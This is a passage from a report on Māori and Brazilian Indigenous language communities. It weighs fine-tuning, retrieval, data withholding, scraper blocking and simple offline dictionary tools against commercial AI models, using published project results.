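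Keegan would eventually like each tribe to have its own language model. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* describes a University of Waikato team's attempt to test how close that goal is. The team ruled out training a model from scratch. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips that cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, or at least $400 million in total. The team instead fine-tuned existing open models, mostly using consumer graphics cards with 11 to 24 gigabytes of memory, and kept the data on campus.

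Nearly all the fine-tuned models that wrote Māori or answered questions performed poorly. GPT-2 XL and GPT Neo, fine-tuned on a public set of about 2,000 sentences, produced Māori words in meaningless sequences. T5, pretrained only on English, could not handle the macrons that mark long vowels, so *tāngata* (people) came out as "tngata". The team fine-tuned Llama 2 on machine-translated questions and answers, short texts about gods and tribes, and university theses. It sometimes replied in English, answered one question by repeating the word "momo" until it reached its length limit, and described the Treaty of Waitangi as an agreement between the governments of India and Asia. InternLM2, which was trained on the theses before it was trained on conversation, translated questions instead of answering them.

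The team blamed these failures mainly on poor or scarce data. Few good question-and-answer datasets exist in Māori, and a native speaker judged the machine-translated ones poor. So the team gave up fine-tuning and tried retrieval, giving unchanged models a document to consult. This worked little better. Several models replied "I dont know", repeated the question or wrote nonsense. Only Mistral's NeMo, which needs about 17 gigabytes of memory, gave answers the team called reasonable, and the published examples come from a single article. The software that looked up the passages had hardly any Māori vocabulary, so it may have retrieved the wrong ones.

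The document's closing summary gives NeMo's accuracy as 82 per cent, but the team describes no test that could have produced this figure, so it is unreliable. The team also tested no models newer than mid-2024. Newer open models would probably do better, but would not solve the shortage of good Māori text.

The models did well on narrow tasks. The largest version of Whisper, unmodified, transcribed a Māori television programme more than 24 minutes long, and did so faster than real time, though Te Hiku's ethical objection to using Whisper still applies. Another model converted doubled vowels to macrons almost perfectly and did reasonably well at restoring missing macrons. A small classifier distinguished machine-translated Māori from authentic Māori with about 98 per cent accuracy, although it tended to flag short sentences wrongly. A language programme could use tools like these to clean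 up the text of old newspapers or to keep machine translations out of its teaching material.

### Holding back the data and the model

IBM's research laboratory in Brazil and the University of São Paulo have worked on Indigenous languages since 2022. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) lists the team's four rules for containing damage. Everyone who handles the data learns about the ethical issues and the danger of releasing it without authorisation. The team does not release data or models, even to other researchers. It tests or deploys a tool only with the community's express permission. It also tells communities about the existing data and models, including their shortcomings, and sets up protocols for controlling them.

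These rules soon mattered in Tenondé Porã, a Guarani Mbya community on the edge of São Paulo, where the team ran 14 school workshops in 2023 for pupils to try out a writing assistant. High-speed internet had reached the community only a year before. After four months, its members were worried about exposing their language and culture online, and they asked the team to stop while they considered how to go on. The team stopped work on the assistant. It had collected no language data from the pupils and published nothing, so there was nothing to recall. OpenAI and Meta could not have stopped with nothing to recall once they had released their speech models.

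The weakness of the arrangement is that IBM and the university still hold the files. These include New Testament translations in 39 languages, which IBM's researchers took mainly from a Bible website. Pinhanez and colleagues treat the translations as potentially toxic material for laboratory use and describe no consent from the 39 peoples. Adding the Bible text improved a Guarani Mbya translator's scores, but 14 of its 300 test outputs showed possible traces of scripture, including two that mentioned Jesus. The team was careful to advise against wider release and leave the final decision to the communities, but the communities still depend on the company's restraint.

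One team's restraint does not bind other teams. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues, 2026) presents open translators between Portuguese and Nheengatu, an Amazonian language that IBM's team had also worked on. IBM's corpus and models were unpublished, so the researchers could not compare the systems directly and built their own corpus. It has 14,500 sentence pairs, twice as many as IBM's. Most come from dictionaries, school books, other texts and the Brazilian constitution, which 15 Indigenous translators had put into Nheengatu. One training run of the smaller model took about 1.3 hours on a graphics card, and renting a card for that long probably costs a few dollars. The researchers compiled their glossary of terms without a community's authorisation, and speakers have not yet evaluated the output.

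Holding a corpus back protects only material that is not already online. The sources for Nheengatu were already public, so IBM's secrecy did not keep the language out of an open model. It did prevent outsiders from checking IBM's results and led other people to repeat the work.

### Blocking scrapers

New entries on the website can still have some protection. The mildest measure is robots.txt, a file in which the school can ask crawlers to stay away. Unless the school is willing to turn away search engines too, it has to list the crawlers one by one, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, and update the list as companies add more. Google offers a separate name, Google-Extended, which lets a site opt out of Gemini training and still appear in Google's search results. The file should never mention a folder of restricted material, because anyone can read the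 file and see where to look.

A stronger method is to set the web server to block crawlers that identify themselves or use IP addresses their owners have published, and to limit how many pages each visitor can open. A learner might look up 20 words in an evening, while a crawler can copy all 2,600 entries in minutes. Companies such as Cloudflare, which handle traffic between a website and its visitors, offer this as a service. The school can also show only one entry per search and not offer the complete list for download.

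A determined scraper can get around all of these measures by posing as an ordinary browser or spreading its requests over thousands of home connections. Even at one page a minute, copying 2,600 entries takes less than two days. Some chatbots also fetch a page when a user asks about it, using a different program from the one that gathers training data, so blocking one may not block the other. Tests meant to stop robots may instead block learners with old phones or screen readers.

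Blocking crawlers is worth an afternoon's work for the open entries because it stops the large ones that obey the rules and slows down the rest. The 400 restricted entries should not be on the web server, because anyone who guesses or is given a page's address can open it, even if nothing links to it.

### What control costs

The best argument against this effort is that the commercial tools are better. According to the Spectrum article that Telkom University reposted, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity answer questions in fluent Māori. The models on Waikato's own hardware could not reliably identify who signed the Treaty. Keegan told Te Ao Māori News that the big companies have billions of dollars and hundreds, maybe thousands, of engineers. Young people will use the tools that work. At the start of July, Tukaki (2026) reported in *#tereo* that Google had launched its voice for Maps, which reaches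 phones and car dashboards everywhere. The Waikato voice was still waiting for its guardians in May. Money spent on servers is also money not spent on teachers, and a boycott doesn't get back the text the companies already have.

This argument is strong for te reo Māori but doesn't apply to many other languages. Māori is an official language with its own broadcasters, and about 30 per cent of New Zealanders can speak more than a few words or phrases of it. A people with thirty speakers, or even several thousand, will usually have no fluent chatbot to give up. For those languages, good data is scarcer than computing power. When Carraro and colleagues added 3,408 sentence pairs to their corpus, a third of them transcribed conversation, the score for translating spoken Nheengatu, which measures how closely the output matches a human translation, roughly doubled in both directions. Switching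 to a model twice the size did not improve translation of speech into Nheengatu. Recorded conversation is the most valuable data, and a community that holds the recordings can decide who gets them.

Even in Māori, the commercial tools fall short. The chatbots write the standard form taught in schools, but Keegan believes young people form a closer bond with the language when they hear their own dialect. No company has much reason to build a separate voice for each tribe. In Scoop (2024), Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, complained that the global companies lagged in pronunciation and involved no proficient speakers in making their tools. Google's later work with the Māori Language Commission addresses that complaint only for place names. A company can also raise its prices or withdraw a product, and speakers have no say.

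Communities that keep control give up quality mainly when they want a general chatbot in a language that the companies already handle well. Te Hiku and Waikato have shown that a community or a local university can build good speech recognition and synthetic voices. Neither was completely independent, since Te Hiku relies on NVIDIA's chips and Waikato accepted Google's money, but both kept the decisions about the recordings in New Zealand.

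A community can use different tools for different purposes. Its learners can ask ChatGPT an ordinary grammar question and still hear the dialect from a voice the tribe controls. For now, most communities should not spend scarce money on their own chatbot. A much better use of that money is a computer to transcribe recordings of elders that nobody has time to transcribe by hand.

### What the dictionary can do without a large model

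The teacher wanted lessons, and making them is mostly simple work. The IBM team's writing assistant looked up words and completed half-typed ones by searching a database, and it suggested the next word with a small classifier. The text of 3,000 entries is probably less than a megabyte, so an app can store the whole dictionary and work offline.

Ordinary software can also make flashcards that bring back forgotten words sooner, play a recording when a learner taps an entry, and create exercises by blanking out a word in its own example sentence. The open entries would give up to 2,600 of these exercises, all from sentences written by people. The community can keep the three groups of entries in separate files. The open entries can go on the website, and the 360 entries for members can go into an app that the community hands out itself. The 40 ceremonial entries can stay on paper or on one offline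 computer, if the people responsible want them written down at all.

A plain text search also helps with sorting. The teacher, or whoever is allowed to see the restricted words, can search the open example sentences for each of the 400 and get a list of entries to check. The search will miss unusual forms of a word and sentences that reveal something secret in ordinary vocabulary, so somebody still has to read the file.

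A commercial chatbot can write these programs without seeing the dictionary. The teacher describes the columns, makes up five entries in English, and asks for a program that turns such a file into a quiz. The Hula platform shows that someone who is not a web developer can build useful software this way. The AI company learns only what the columns are called. The teacher should then run the program on the real file with the internet off, in case it tries to send data anywhere.

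Transcribing old recordings requires a trained model, and a speech model on the community's own computer can do it. Translating new sentences also requires one, but the dictionary is too small to train it. If each open entry had one translated sentence, the teacher would have 2,600 pairs. IBM's team trained its Guarani Mbya translator on 3,155 pairs, and about two thirds of its translations ranged from mostly incorrect to very wrong. Only 7 per cent were good enough to use without editing.

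The team's Nheengatu translator improved after its training data was corrected. The first version learned from 6,804 sentence pairs, and 42 per cent of its output was very wrong. The team then checked every pair by hand, removed about 6 per cent and corrected basic errors in about 10 per cent. With the cleaned data, 48 per cent of the output was nearly perfect and 27 per cent unusable. Carraro and colleagues point out that IBM's test sentences were drawn at random from the same collection as the training data, so the translator would probably do worse on unfamiliar text. Still, a fluent speaker correcting example sentences does more for a future translator than a bigger computer would, and learners can use the corrected sentences straight away.
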